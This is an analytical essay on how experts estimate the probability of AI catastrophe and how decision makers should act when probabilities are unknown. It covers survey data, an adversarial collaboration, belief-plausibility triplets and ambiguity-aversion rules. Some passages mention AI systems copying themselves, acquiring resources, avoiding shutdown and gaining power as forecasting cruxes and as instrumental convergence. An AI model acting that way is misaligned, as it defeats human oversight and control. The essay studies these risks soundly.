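| Respondents | Outcome | Deadline | Condition | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute experts | AI-driven event with 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage | 2050 | none | 62% |
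| The same experts | AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years | 2030; 2050; 2100 | slow AI progress | 0.08%; 1%; 2% |
| The same experts | AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years | 2030; 2050; 2100 | rapid AI progress | 1%; 5%; 10% |
| Saeri and colleagues' experts | catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities | 2030 | no new measures | 21.5% |
| The same experts | catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities | 2030 | pragmatic measures | 12% |

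The institute reports medians, while Saeri and colleagues report means, which a few very high answers can raise. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, 1,321 people estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median estimate was 5 per cent and the mean was 16.2 per cent.

Small changes of wording can matter too. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that an audience at Harvard gave a median answer of about 50 per cent to nearly the same question. But the organisers had added the word "unimpeded" and offered ranges instead of a blank space. The audience had also chosen to attend an event on the subject, and AI had advanced for more than two years in between. Nobody can tell how much each difference contributed.

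Of the three things to hold fixed, surveys most often neglect policy. In Saeri and colleagues' study, the estimate for dangerous capabilities fell from 21.5 to 12 per cent when experts imagined organisations and governments making "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts". The researchers deliberately kept that description short, and acknowledge that experts may have pictured different measures. The institute's panel fixed the speed of AI progress but left policy open, and some of its forecasters expected early disasters to prompt protective rules before deaths reached a tenth of humanity. A low estimate may therefore already reflect an expectation that governments will act, and an official who cites it as a reason to do nothing has misread it. It is safer to name a specific measure and ask experts for the probability with and without it.

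Forecasts also go out of date. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a 2025 survey about the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous problems in mathematics. One quarter of the experts gave an 81 per cent chance that AI would solve one by 2040, and another quarter gave only 30 per cent. Those experts could not have seen OpenAI's October 2026 account of AI's progress in mathematics, which Klainerman cites. Older median estimates of the chance of catastrophe likewise come from people who had not seen what AI can now do. An older study can still be useful if it examined why people disagreed.

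### The adversarial collaboration

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the most thorough attempt to do so, an adversarial collaboration in April and May 2023 in which opponents worked together to find out what divided them. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 11 people sceptical of AI risk, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about it, mostly researchers recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. All 22 estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either human extinction or a collapse, beginning before 2100, that keeps the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

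The project lasted eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it, and the median concerned participant spent 31. They argued on an online forum. Every two weeks, each participant also had a call with someone from the other side, and both had to summarise the other's view. The sceptics also questioned AI risk experts in seminars. By the end, both groups could summarise the opposing arguments well.

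Their estimates barely moved. The sceptics' median went from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent and the concerned group's from 25 to 20 per cent. Some of this movement had little to do with the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said that governments and the public were taking AI more seriously than they had expected. OpenAI had recently released GPT-4, and regulators were starting to respond. The question did not specify a policy, so news about policy changed the answers.

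The participants' main task was to find "cruxes", questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change people's minds about the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100. They and the organisers came up with about 250 ideas and turned the most promising into forecasting questions. For each question, participants estimated how likely a yes was and how likely they would then consider existential catastrophe. The organisers could use these estimates to calculate how far apart two people's views of the risk would be, on average, once they knew the answer.

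One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar evaluation group would find, before 2030, that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Such a finding would worry the sceptics, who distrusted theoretical arguments but said a demonstration would shift their views. The concerned group would be reassured if there were no such finding, because several more years of progress would have passed without the danger appearing. But learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, a reduction of roughly 5 per cent.

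That figure is an average over possible answers, and a single answer can change a forecast much more. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of someone who starts with a forecast of 25 per cent and sees a 20 per cent chance of a reassuring answer. That answer would lower her forecast to 6.2 per cent, and the other would raise it to 29.7 per cent. At least half of each group had a question that was about as informative for them as this one, but the two groups' questions mostly differed. The concerned participants wanted to know how research on controlling AI would go, and the sceptics wanted to see whether lethal technologies would appear or AI systems would try to gain power. Evidence that resolves one side's doubts may therefore not change the other side's views.

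### Probabilities, worldviews or values

The definition of catastrophe explains only a little of the gap. When the organisers asked about AI killing more than 60 per cent of humanity within five years, a much lower bar than a collapse lasting a million years, the medians were 1 per cent and 32 per cent.

The two groups also agreed that very capable AI was coming. The median sceptic gave a 90 per cent chance, and the median concerned participant 88 per cent, that AI would outperform humans in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant fields by 2100. They differed greatly over what would happen next and how fast. Asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the median concerned participant said 2045 and the median sceptic 2450. Their estimates of the chance of a set of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years were close, at 40 per cent for the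 concerned group and 30 per cent for the sceptics. That question had a later deadline and also included outcomes short of collapse, such as the loss of half the population or a severe fall in well-being, so the comparison does not show how much of the convergence came from timing alone.

The two groups based these forecasts on different views of how the world works. The sceptics started from the fact that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the extinction of many large mammals after humans arrived on most continents, and they put more trust in theoretical arguments with many steps. These disagreements are about which past cases AI resembles and what counts as evidence, so they concern the probability of catastrophe. They are still hard to settle, because few observations before 2030 would show which starting point is better.

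Values seem to have mattered less, though the project was not designed to measure them. One sceptic said that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another thought that a 1 per cent chance of 60 per cent of humanity dying called for the same policy response as a 25 per cent chance. For people with such a low threshold, part of the gap between the two sides' estimates makes no difference to the decision. But the median sceptic put the risk of existential catastrophe at 0.12 per cent, and nobody systematically asked the participants how much risk they would accept. That question, which the previous section used to tell the two kinds of ambiguity apart, would have shown whether the sceptics opposed strict measures or only doubted the other side's estimates.

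Public debate shows a similar pattern. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) used language models to break down the arguments of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast and find the premises on which opposing speakers conflicted. On existential risk, the guests disagreed mainly about forecasts and what causes what. For example, the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both regard extinction as unacceptable, but differ on how quickly AI will become capable and whether people could recover from a failure.

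Values and definitions played a much larger part when the guests discussed AI and human relationships. Huberman did not dispute another guest's figures showing that people felt less lonely with an AI companion, but he questioned whether relief from an artificial partner was the good that mattered. Their exchange is an example of interpretative ambiguity. Koçak and colleagues note, however, that speakers left about 42 per cent of their value premises unstated, so the language models had to infer them. People arguing about whether AI will kill everyone also have little occasion to say what chance of it they would tolerate.

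Another possible explanation is that sceptics do not know the arguments. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, mostly academics. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe.) Their answers fell into two clusters, one treating AI as a controllable tool that people can always switch off, and the other as an agent that may develop a drive to preserve itself. The survey also asked about "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue similar intermediate ones, such as avoiding shutdown. Of the respondents, 63 per cent had never heard of it or had heard only the name. Respondents who knew the idea better were less likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated.

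Field suggests that some scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than disagreement. The correlation is weak, at −0.23, and the causation may run the other way, since people who worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers. Only about a tenth of those invited took part. The adversarial collaboration is also evidence against Field's explanation, because its sceptics studied the arguments for weeks and hardly changed their estimates.

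Field's respondents rated statements instead of giving probabilities, and such ratings can mix the two kinds of ambiguity. Of the respondents, 43 per cent agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated, and 77 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them. If the same people rated both statements, at least a fifth agreed with both. They may think the probability is lower than others claim but still too high to ignore, so it would be a mistake to read their first answer as opposition to precaution.

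### Recording what an expert does not know

Even when a question is well defined, a single number cannot show how much evidence lies behind the answer. Lohn (2026) proposes a way to record this in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief published in May 2026 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The brief begins with a six-sided die of which someone has seen only three faces, one with a star and two blank.

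Lohn calls the strength of the evidence for a star on the next roll belief. It is 1/6, because only one of the six faces is known to have a star. Plausibility measures how possible a star is given the evidence. It is 4/6, because only two faces are known to lack a star and the other four might have one. The gap between belief and plausibility, 3/6, represents the three unseen faces and is a measure of ignorance. Someone who has to give a probability might say 1/3, because one of the three visible faces has a star.

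Lohn writes an expert's judgement about catastrophe as a triplet [*C*, *N*, *I*], where *C* is the certainty that it will happen, *N* is the certainty that it will not, and *I* is the ignorance. The three add up to 1. For the die, the triplet is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Belief is *C* and plausibility is *C* + *I*. Lohn calculates the probability as *C*/(*C* + *N*), which leaves ignorance out.

Very different states of knowledge can then give the same probability. The concerned group in the adversarial collaboration began with a median of 0.25. This could represent [0.25, 0.75, 0], the judgement of someone who knows everything relevant and thinks catastrophe fairly unlikely, or [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], the judgement of someone who knows almost nothing, since 0.001/0.004 is also 0.25. Plausibility is 0.25 in the first case and 0.997 in the second. A policymaker who hears only "25 per cent" cannot tell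 whether the expert faces something close to ordinary risk, as in the first case, or almost pure probability ambiguity, as in the second.

Different probabilities can also come from the same belief in catastrophe. The sceptics began at 0.001 and the concerned group at 0.25. Lohn shows that both groups could in principle have found the case for catastrophe equally strong, with illustrative triplets of [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] for the sceptics and [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] for the concerned. They would then have disagreed only about the case against catastrophe and about how much they did not know. Given the groups' arguments, though, Lohn thinks it more likely that the concerned had high values of *C* and the sceptics high values of *N*.

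The formula for probability assumes that what nobody has seen resembles what people have seen. One could instead split the ignorance evenly between the two outcomes. The die would then have a 5/12 chance of a star, and [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] would give a probability of 0.499. For Ellsberg's unknown urn, where the triplet for red is [0, 0, 1], Lohn's formula gives zero divided by zero. The triplet is therefore most useful when the expert supplies it directly. Besides asking for the probability, Lohn recommends asking how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it will not.

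### Combining experts who conflict

Suppose one expert is 15 per cent certain of catastrophe and another is 20 per cent certain. The combined judgement depends on what the remaining 85 and 80 per cent mean. If they represent ignorance, neither expert has any evidence against catastrophe. The evidence for it fails only if both experts' evidence fails, which has a weight of 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68, so the combined belief in catastrophe is 0.32, higher than either expert's.

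If the remainders represent certainty that there will be no catastrophe, the experts conflict. Multiplying their figures gives a weight of 0.03 to both expecting catastrophe, 0.68 to both ruling it out, and 0.29 to conflict, where one expects it and the other rules it out. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance, giving [0.03, 0.68, 0.29]. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and scales up the other weights, giving [0.042, 0.958, 0]. Under both rules, the combined belief in catastrophe is lower than either expert's, because two independent sources of evidence against catastrophe reinforce each other.

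Both rules assume that the experts have independent evidence. When two people have read the same articles and drawn different conclusions, Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling, which resembles averaging. With equal weights, it takes the square root of the product of each pair of figures and rescales the results to add up to 1. The last three rows of the table are for an analyst who trusts each expert only 30 per cent, and so multiplies their certainties by 0.3 and counts the rest as ignorance.

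| What the remainder means | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| ignorance | Dempster or Yager | 0.32 | 1 |
| certainty of no catastrophe | Dempster | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| certainty of no catastrophe | Yager | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| certainty of no catastrophe, trusted 30% | Dempster | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| certainty of no catastrophe, trusted 30% | Yager | 0.076 | 0.59 |
| certainty of no catastrophe, trusted 30% | logarithmic pooling | 0.052 | 0.75 |

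The same two opening figures thus give a belief anywhere from 0.03 to 0.32, depending on the analyst's choices. AI experts have mostly seen the same models, papers and incidents, so their judgements are rarely independent, and pooling will often suit them better than the other two rules. Lohn calls the variety of methods and results an important shortcoming, and warns that some combinations are paradoxical. Suppose one expert puts 0.99 on a catastrophe caused by misuse and 0.01 on one caused by an accident, while another puts 0.99 on no catastrophe and 0.01 on an accident. An accident is the only outcome that both experts consider possible, so Dempster's rule makes it certain.

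Belief and plausibility may also be no more accurate than probabilities. Experts have had less practice in estimating them, and nobody can check the estimates against a record of catastrophes. Lohn's main argument for them is that they communicate risk better. This is convincing for the triplets, which show how much of an estimate rests on evidence. It is less convincing for the combined figures, because readers can't see the analyst's choices in them, just as they can't tell from a single probability how much the expert doesn't know.

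### How much destruction counts

Lohn sets aside the question of how much destruction makes an event catastrophic, so the method cannot detect when experts have different events in mind and may record the difference as conflict or ignorance. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel gave 62 per cent for the smaller harm by 2050, and 5 per cent for the deaths of a tenth of humanity if AI progresses rapidly. If an analyst treated these as two experts' certainties about the same "catastrophe", the triplets would be [0.62, 0.38, 0] and [0.05, 0.95, 0], and the conflict between them would be 0.61. Yager's rule would then report 61 per cent ignorance, although the figures are compatible and come from a single panel. Lohn's brief sometimes calls the concerned group's 0.25 a probability of extinction, although the group's question also covered collapse.

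Stating the outcome precisely prevents this confusion, but somebody still has to choose the outcome. Saeri and colleagues used a scale that puts a million deaths, $100 billion in losses and "authoritarian lock-in" on the same level. They acknowledge that these may not be equivalent, and that lock-in might belong nearer to 100 million deaths. They also asked about risks to the welfare of AI systems, but the scale had no category for harm to an AI, and several experts said their ratings reflected uncertainty about the framing. The experts lacked an agreed view of what counts as harm and to whom, which is governance ambiguity. Recording this as a larger *I* in a triplet would misrepresent it as missing evidence.

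An interviewer can keep the two apart by asking about several specific outcomes, each with a date and a stated policy. For each outcome, the expert gives a probability, rates the strength of the evidence for and against, and separately states the highest probability at which they would still allow the activity. Differences in this last answer do not belong in a combined estimate of risk, because they reflect how much risk each expert would tolerate, and experts have no special authority on that question.

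### Should these probabilities guide policy?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should not rely on such estimates at all. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways. The first is to count similar past events, as car insurers do, but nothing in the past resembles extinction by AI. The second is to calculate from a reliable theory. Astronomers can do this for asteroids by extrapolating from thousands of small impacts, but there is no comparable theory of how technology and governments will develop. The third is personal judgement, which they call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

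They think a good track record helps little, because scores on everyday questions are almost no evidence of skill at forecasting very rare events. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never reports less than 1 per cent, even for a one-in-a-million event. It would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule, and a trillion under another, to be 95 per cent sure that the better forecaster scores higher. A habit of exaggerating tiny risks could therefore go unnoticed indefinitely. They suspect that such exaggeration is common, because people who already worry about AI are more likely to study it or take up forecasting.

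A related problem with surveys is who chooses to answer them. In its *FAQ*, the research group AI Impacts responds to one criticism of its surveys by explaining that it assigned questions to respondents at random, so those who answered any one question represent all respondents. This is a good answer about the people who took part, but it does not address whether worried researchers were more willing to take part.

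Narayanan and Kapoor's last argument, about legitimacy, is that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They think a risk estimate with no method behind it cannot justify stopping AI development, though multiplying even a 1 per cent risk by billions of lives could seem to do so. They accept forecasts of more ordinary milestones, such as AI's effects on jobs. They want governments to adopt policies that suit a range of risk estimates and help even if the risk is negligible.

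A reader commenting beneath the essay raises the most important objection. If nobody knows the probability, nobody can be confident that it is low, or that restricting AI would make things worse, as Narayanan and Kapoor say it probably would. A policy that suits a range of estimates also has to work if the risk is high. Narayanan and Kapoor explain in a footnote that they left out reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk, because the burden of proof lies with those who want to restrict freedom. That position is defensible, but evidence about AI cannot establish it, because it is a judgement about which mistake is worse. The dispute about the quality of forecasts is therefore partly normative.

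Ezra Karger, one of the researchers behind the adversarial collaboration, gives a more practical reply in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. He argues that people who make decisions about complex topics already rely on forecasts, their own or other people's, without stating them. If they refuse to write down a number, they still rely on a guess, but one that is harder to criticise. Karger does not claim that forecasts alone are enough.

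Another reader of the essay argues that probabilities are useless here because AI risk has no baseline. For an asteroid, forecasters can estimate the risk if nobody intervenes and then estimate how much intervention would reduce it. With AI, companies already make their systems more controllable just to sell them. Comparing two specified policies avoids part of the problem, because the official needs to know only how much the risk differs between them, although that difference will be uncertain too.

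Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism is strongest against a single probability quoted without a definition, a date or reasons. It doesn't justify replacing that figure with a very low one. A range with stated assumptions is still useful, because an official can check whether a proposed measure is worth its cost at both ends. If the measure is worth it at only one end, the official needs a decision rule that doesn't require a single probability.

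## Choosing when probabilities are unknown

Economists developed rules of this kind largely to explain how people bet on another urn from Ellsberg's 1961 paper. The urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. People choose first between a bet on red and a bet on black, then between a bet that wins on red or yellow and one that wins on black or yellow.

| Bet | Red ball (30) | Black ball | Yellow ball | Chance of winning |
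|---|---|---|---|---|
| red | $100 | $0 | $0 | 1/3 |
| black | $0 | $100 | $0 | 0 to 2/3 |
| red or yellow | $100 | $0 | $100 | 1/3 to 1 |
| black or yellow | $0 | $100 | $100 | 2/3 |

Most people choose red from the first pair and "black or yellow" from the second. Machina and Siniscalchi (2013), in *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion*, explain why no single probability assignment fits both choices. Preferring red to black implies P(red) > P(black). Preferring "black or yellow" to "red or yellow" implies P(black) + P(yellow) > P(red) + P(yellow). Subtracting P(yellow) from both sides gives P(black) > P(red), which contradicts the first inequality.

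When choosing between the urn bets, most people break Savage's "sure-thing principle", which says that a result the options share should not affect the choice between them. If a yellow ball is drawn, both bets in the first pair pay nothing and both bets in the second pay $100. Yet most people choose the bet that includes red in the first pair and switch to the one that includes black in the second, because black and yellow together make a known 60 balls. Ellsberg considered this behaviour deliberate and orderly, and thought a simple rule could describe it.

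### Four rules

All four rules below start from a set of probability assignments, *C*. For the urn, *C* contains every assignment that gives red 1/3 and divides the other 2/3 between black and yellow. For an expert's judgement, belief and plausibility could be the lower and upper bounds on the probabilities in *C*. Let EU(*f*, *p*) be the expected utility of option *f* under the assignment *p*.

Maxmin expected utility, which Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler introduced in 1989, values each option at its lowest expected utility:

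*V*(*f*) = min EU(*f*, *p*) over all *p* in *C*

If we measure utility in dollars, a bet on red is worth 100 × 1/3, or 33.3. Black is worth 0, because there may be no black balls. Red or yellow is worth 33.3, because there may be no yellow balls, and black or yellow is worth 66.7 whatever the mix. The rule therefore leads to the same choices that most people make. Plain maximin, which ignores probabilities, cannot rank the bets, since any of them may pay nothing.

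A variant takes a weighted average of the worst and best expected utilities, where *α* is a number from 0 to 1 that expresses pessimism:

*V*(*f*) = *α* × min EU(*f*, *p*) + (1 − *α*) × max EU(*f*, *p*)

When *α* is 1, the rule is maxmin. In the urn example, any *α* above one half gives the usual choices, and any *α* below one half reverses both.

The smooth model, which Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji published in 2005, uses the whole set instead of its ends. The person gives each assignment a weight, *μ*(*p*), for how likely it is to be the right one, and applies a function *φ* to each expected utility before averaging:

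*V*(*f*) = Σ *μ*(*p*) × *φ*(EU(*f*, *p*))

If *φ* is a straight line, this is ordinary expected utility. If *φ* flattens as it rises, as a square root does, poor odds count for more than equally likely good odds, and the person is ambiguity averse. Suppose *φ* is the square root and the person thinks the 60 balls are equally likely to be all black or all yellow. A bet on black then scores ½√0 + ½√66.7 = 4.08. Since 4.08 is the square root of 16.7, the bet is worth as much to that person as a certain $16.70.

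Minimax regret goes back to Savage himself, in 1951. An option's regret under *p* is how far it falls short of the best option available, and the rule picks the option whose largest regret is smallest:

*R*(*f*) = max over *p* in *C* of [max over *g* of EU(*g*, *p*) − EU(*f*, *p*)]

A bet on red has its largest regret when all 60 balls are black, because black would then have been worth 33.3 more. A bet on black has the same largest regret when none of them are black, so the two bets tie, as do the bets in the second pair. Minimax regret therefore needs no single probability, but it shows no ambiguity aversion here because it takes into account the possibility that the unknown odds are good as much as the possibility that they are bad.

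| Rule | Red | Black | Red or yellow | Black or yellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility, with black and yellow equally likely | 33.3 | 33.3 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| Maxmin expected utility | 33.3 | 0 | 33.3 | 66.7 |
| Weighted worst and best, *α* = 0.7 | 33.3 | 20 | 53.3 | 66.7 |
| Smooth model, as a certain amount of equal value | 33.3 | 16.7 | 62.2 | 66.7 |
| Largest regret within the pair (lower is better) | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 |

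### What the rules require of a regulator

In the earlier dispute over unknown odds, the probability of a loss of 20 lay between 0.01 and 0.20, so approving an AI system was worth between 0.8 and −3. Refusing was worth 0.

Maxmin requires only the ends of the range. Under this rule, the regulator refuses approval because its lowest value, −3, is worse than the 0 from refusing. But whoever chooses which estimates to include in the range may then determine the decision. If the highest estimate, 0.20, comes from one expert and the next-highest is 0.04, leaving that expert out raises the lowest value of approval from −3 to 0.2, and the regulator approves.

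The weighted variant also requires a value for *α*, which no evidence about the system can determine. The regulator approves if *α* is below about 0.21.

The smooth model requires the most from the regulator, who must say how likely each probability is when the original problem was that she lacked such knowledge. Suppose only 0.01 and 0.20 are possible. An ambiguity-neutral regulator would approve if she were more than 79 per cent confident in the lower figure. A strongly cautious one, with *φ*(*x*) = 1 − e^(−*x*), would have to be more than 97 per cent confident. The model's advantage is that it uses any evidence favouring one part of the range, and a far-fetched estimate given little weight has little effect unless the harm is very large.

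Minimax regret requires a full list of options. If the only options are to approve or refuse, the largest regret is 3 for approving and 0.8 for refusing, so the regulator refuses. Suppose a third option is to approve the system at five times the scale, with every gain and loss five times as large. This option would be worth 4 if the probability is 0.01 and −15 if it is 0.20. The largest regret is then 4 for refusing, 3.2 for ordinary approval and 15 for the larger scale, so the regulator approves the system at its ordinary scale. A company could therefore change the decision by submitting an extravagant plan that nobody would accept.

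### When people avoid unknown odds and when they seek them

Ambiguity aversion is common but far from universal. *An Ellsberg paradox for ambiguity aversion* (Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang, 2022) cites a survey of 39 experiments like Ellsberg's, in which slightly more than half of the participants were ambiguity averse on average.

Researchers have mostly studied choices involving gains. Baillon, Cabantous and Wakker (2012) note in *Aggregating Imprecise or Conflicting Beliefs* that most studies of losses find that people prefer the unknown odds. This preference also depends on how likely the loss is. People tend to treat an unknown chance as closer to fifty-fifty than the evidence suggests, so an imprecise small chance of loss seems worse than a precise one, and an imprecise large chance seems better. If this carries over to AI, people would be most averse to ambiguity about rare catastrophes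 and might welcome it for harms they think likely.

Baillon and colleagues also distinguished imprecise expert estimates from conflicting ones. In two experiments, participants considered a possible loss of money whose probability two experts had estimated. The experts either gave the same range, such as 0 to 20 per cent (imprecision), or different precise figures, such as 0 and 20 per cent (conflict). The researchers then found the known probability of loss that each participant considered as bad as the uncertain one.

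When experts gave imprecise estimates, participants overweighted small chances and underweighted large ones, as in earlier work. When experts conflicted, the pattern reversed, because participants gave extra weight to an expert who expressed certainty. If one expert says that a loss is impossible and the other says 20 per cent, people lean towards the first. Earlier studies had disagreed about whether people treat imprecision and conflict differently, and Baillon and colleagues' finding applies to conflicts where one expert is certain. This matters for anyone who hears experts on AI catastrophe, because their estimates run from near zero to near certainty and an expert can gain influence by sounding sure. Baillon and colleagues advise ensuring that experts gain nothing by exaggerating.

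Another experiment separated ordinary risk from doubt about models. In *Three layers of uncertainty*, Aydogan, Berger and colleagues (2022) asked 125 students at Bocconi University to value bets on decks of red and black cards. One deck was equally likely to be 25 or 75 per cent black, so the students knew all the odds. Another was also 25 or 75 per cent black, but the students didn't know how likely each was, which resembles having two experts and not knowing which to trust. A third was probably 25 or 75 per cent black but might have some other composition, as when both experts may be wrong. The researchers also used versions with 0 and 100 per cent black instead of 25 and 75.

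On average, students would give up 8.4 per cent of their expected payoff to avoid not knowing which composition was right, and a further 5.3 per cent to avoid the possibility that neither was. They also tended to prefer a deck that was simply half black to the first deck, although both gave an even chance. Part of what looks like ambiguity aversion may therefore be a dislike of complicated descriptions. Repeating the experiment with risk professionals gave similar results. So did an online version that showed different decks to different people, which makes it unlikely that the students were only reacting to the contrast between decks.

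### Is it rational to avoid ambiguity?

Bayesians think that a rational person can always assign a probability. Marinacci (2015), in *Model Uncertainty*, traces this view to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, who in the 1920s defined a person's probability for an event by her willingness to bet on it. Even a unique event can therefore have a probability. A Bayesian who is unsure which mix of balls is in the urn assigns a probability to each mix and uses these as weights to average the chances of drawing each colour. If she has no reason to favour black or yellow, she gives each a probability of one third and is indifferent between the bets in both pairs.

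There is also a practical argument for indifference. Someone who tosses a coin to decide whether to bet on black or yellow has a one-third chance of winning whatever the mix, the same as with red. She can therefore remove the ambiguity without lowering her chance of winning. This works because any change in the mix that makes black less likely makes yellow more likely by the same amount. A regulator usually has no such opposite bet, since refusing an AI system brings no reward if the system would have been dangerous.

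Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2009), in *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?*, reply that being able to name a probability is not enough. They imagine a notice for a talk on "Cydophines and Abordites", two words the reader has never seen. A Bayesian must assign a probability to the claim that all cydophines are abordites, but any figure would be arbitrary, and Gilboa and colleagues think it irrational to insist on one. Savage's rules only require a person's choices to be consistent, so someone who is certain that smoking is harmless can satisfy them all and never change her mind, whatever the evidence. Gilboa and colleagues want beliefs to be justified too. They think there may be no perfectly rational choice when consistency and justification conflict, and they admit that maxmin breaks a rule that looks reasonable.

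### Plans that people abandon and information they refuse

Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, argue against ambiguity aversion by examining what happens when people learn something. Their urn holds 120 balls in the same proportions as Ellsberg's, so their examples work equally well with 90 balls and the maxmin rule. Suppose a woman has bet on black or yellow, which she values at 66.7. Before the bet becomes final, she will hear whether the ball is yellow. If it is, she wins. Otherwise, she may keep her bet, which can now win only on black, or switch to red.

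Once she hears that the ball is not yellow, the probability of red lies between 1/3 and 1, and the probability of black between 0 and 2/3. Under maxmin, a bet on red is now worth 33.3 and a bet on black 0, so she switches to red. But a plan to switch is equivalent to a bet on red or yellow, which she valued at only 33.3 before the draw.

If she does not foresee the switch, she can end up paying a small fee for the arrangement and getting only red or yellow, which she could have had for nothing. If she does foresee it, she would pay up to 33.3 to avoid hearing whether the ball is yellow. Al-Najjar and Weinstein consider it absurd for a rational person to pay to remain ignorant.

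Some theorists let her keep to her plan by discarding the probabilities that would make her switch. Here she would have to ignore every mix with fewer than 15 black balls, although what she heard did not rule those mixes out. Keeping to a plan can also make her choice depend on money already spent. Suppose bets on red or black pay nothing for a yellow ball, but she can pay a fee in advance to receive $100 for yellow as well. If the fee is $30, she pays it and plans to bet on black, because 66.7 − 30 is more than 33.3. If the fee is $40, she declines and bets on red. If the ball is not yellow, she faces the same choice between red and black with the same odds in both cases, yet her bet depends on whether she paid a fee she can't get back.

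Another proposal is to use the rule only where no such conflict arises, for example when she will learn whether the ball is red. Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that a theory of rational choice should also cover how to use other information.

In *Two out of three ain't bad*, Siniscalchi accepts most of these examples but denies that they show irrationality. People would like to be free to have any attitude to ambiguity, to judge a later choice only by what can still happen, and always to carry out their earlier plans, but in general they can have only two of the three. Savage's theory keeps the last two by ruling out ambiguity aversion. Siniscalchi agrees that paying a fee for a worse bet is irrational, but defends the woman who foresees the switch. If she hears about the yellow ball, she will no longer carry out her plan, but the news would do her no harm if she could bind herself to black.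 She is therefore weighing the value of information against the value of commitment.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein had already rejected that comparison, arguing that a craving for nicotine is a physical fact, whereas a person can change how she thinks about odds. Siniscalchi answers that if she still has these preferences after thinking them over, a critic who says she should be embarrassed is only expressing a taste.

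Siniscalchi's reply shows that the behaviour is coherent, but a decision maker who behaves this way still loses out by refusing useful information. A regulator who uses maxmin can reduce that loss by announcing, before a safety test, what she will do after each result. However, she may then have to carry out a decision that maxmin would reject once the result is known.

### Considered preference or mistake?

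Al-Najjar and Weinstein suspect that Ellsberg's choices come from a habit that works well elsewhere. People who offer a bet or sell a used car often know more than the customer does, so it makes sense to be suspicious. The habit is unhelpful in a laboratory where nobody has tampered with the urn. On this account, caution about AI may still be sensible, because a developer usually knows more about its system than the regulator does, and someone who wants to misuse the system will look for its weakest safeguard.

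Kuzmics and colleagues found direct evidence that Ellsberg's choices can be mistakes. They offered 27 people $10 for correctly betting on the colour of a ball drawn from one of two urns. The first urn held 49 white balls and 51 red, and people could bet on white. The second held 100 green and yellow balls in an unknown mix, and people could bet on either colour. Participants would also see two sample draws from the second urn, and they stated in advance how they would bet after each possible result.

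Eighteen of the 27 participants chose plans that bet on white after two or more of the four possible results, though with so few participants the true share could be anywhere from 46 to 83 per cent. Seventeen of them bet on white after both mixed results. Green followed by yellow is as likely as yellow followed by green, so someone who bets on green after one order and yellow after the other wins half the time across the two, whatever the mix. White wins only 49 per cent of the time. The standard models of ambiguity aversion all rule out a plan that does worse than another whatever the mix. Fifteen of the 17 said that they would also have chosen white without any samples, so they may have had the same motive as people who choose the known urn in Ellsberg's own experiment.

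*Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion* (2023) reports an experiment in which experimenters explained to participants how to hedge between the two colours. After the explanation, Ellsberg's choice became more common where models of ambiguity aversion allow it and less common where they do not. Many participants had misunderstood the standard description of the urns, so confusion explains some of the choices in earlier experiments. But the dislike of unknown odds persisted when people understood the problem better, which supports the view that it can be a considered preference.

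### Deciding for other people

Even if people may rationally avoid ambiguity in their own choices, an official might not be justified in doing so on their behalf. Gilboa and colleagues imagine a health official deciding whether to add a vaccine to the standard programme for newborns. The vaccine will prevent deaths from a virus but may cause others, and nobody knows either probability. Some babies will probably die whatever she decides, and she will have to face their parents. Gilboa and colleagues think it would be irrational for her to act on arbitrarily chosen probabilities. The usual alternatives they describe are to keep to an accepted default or to choose the option whose worst case is least bad.

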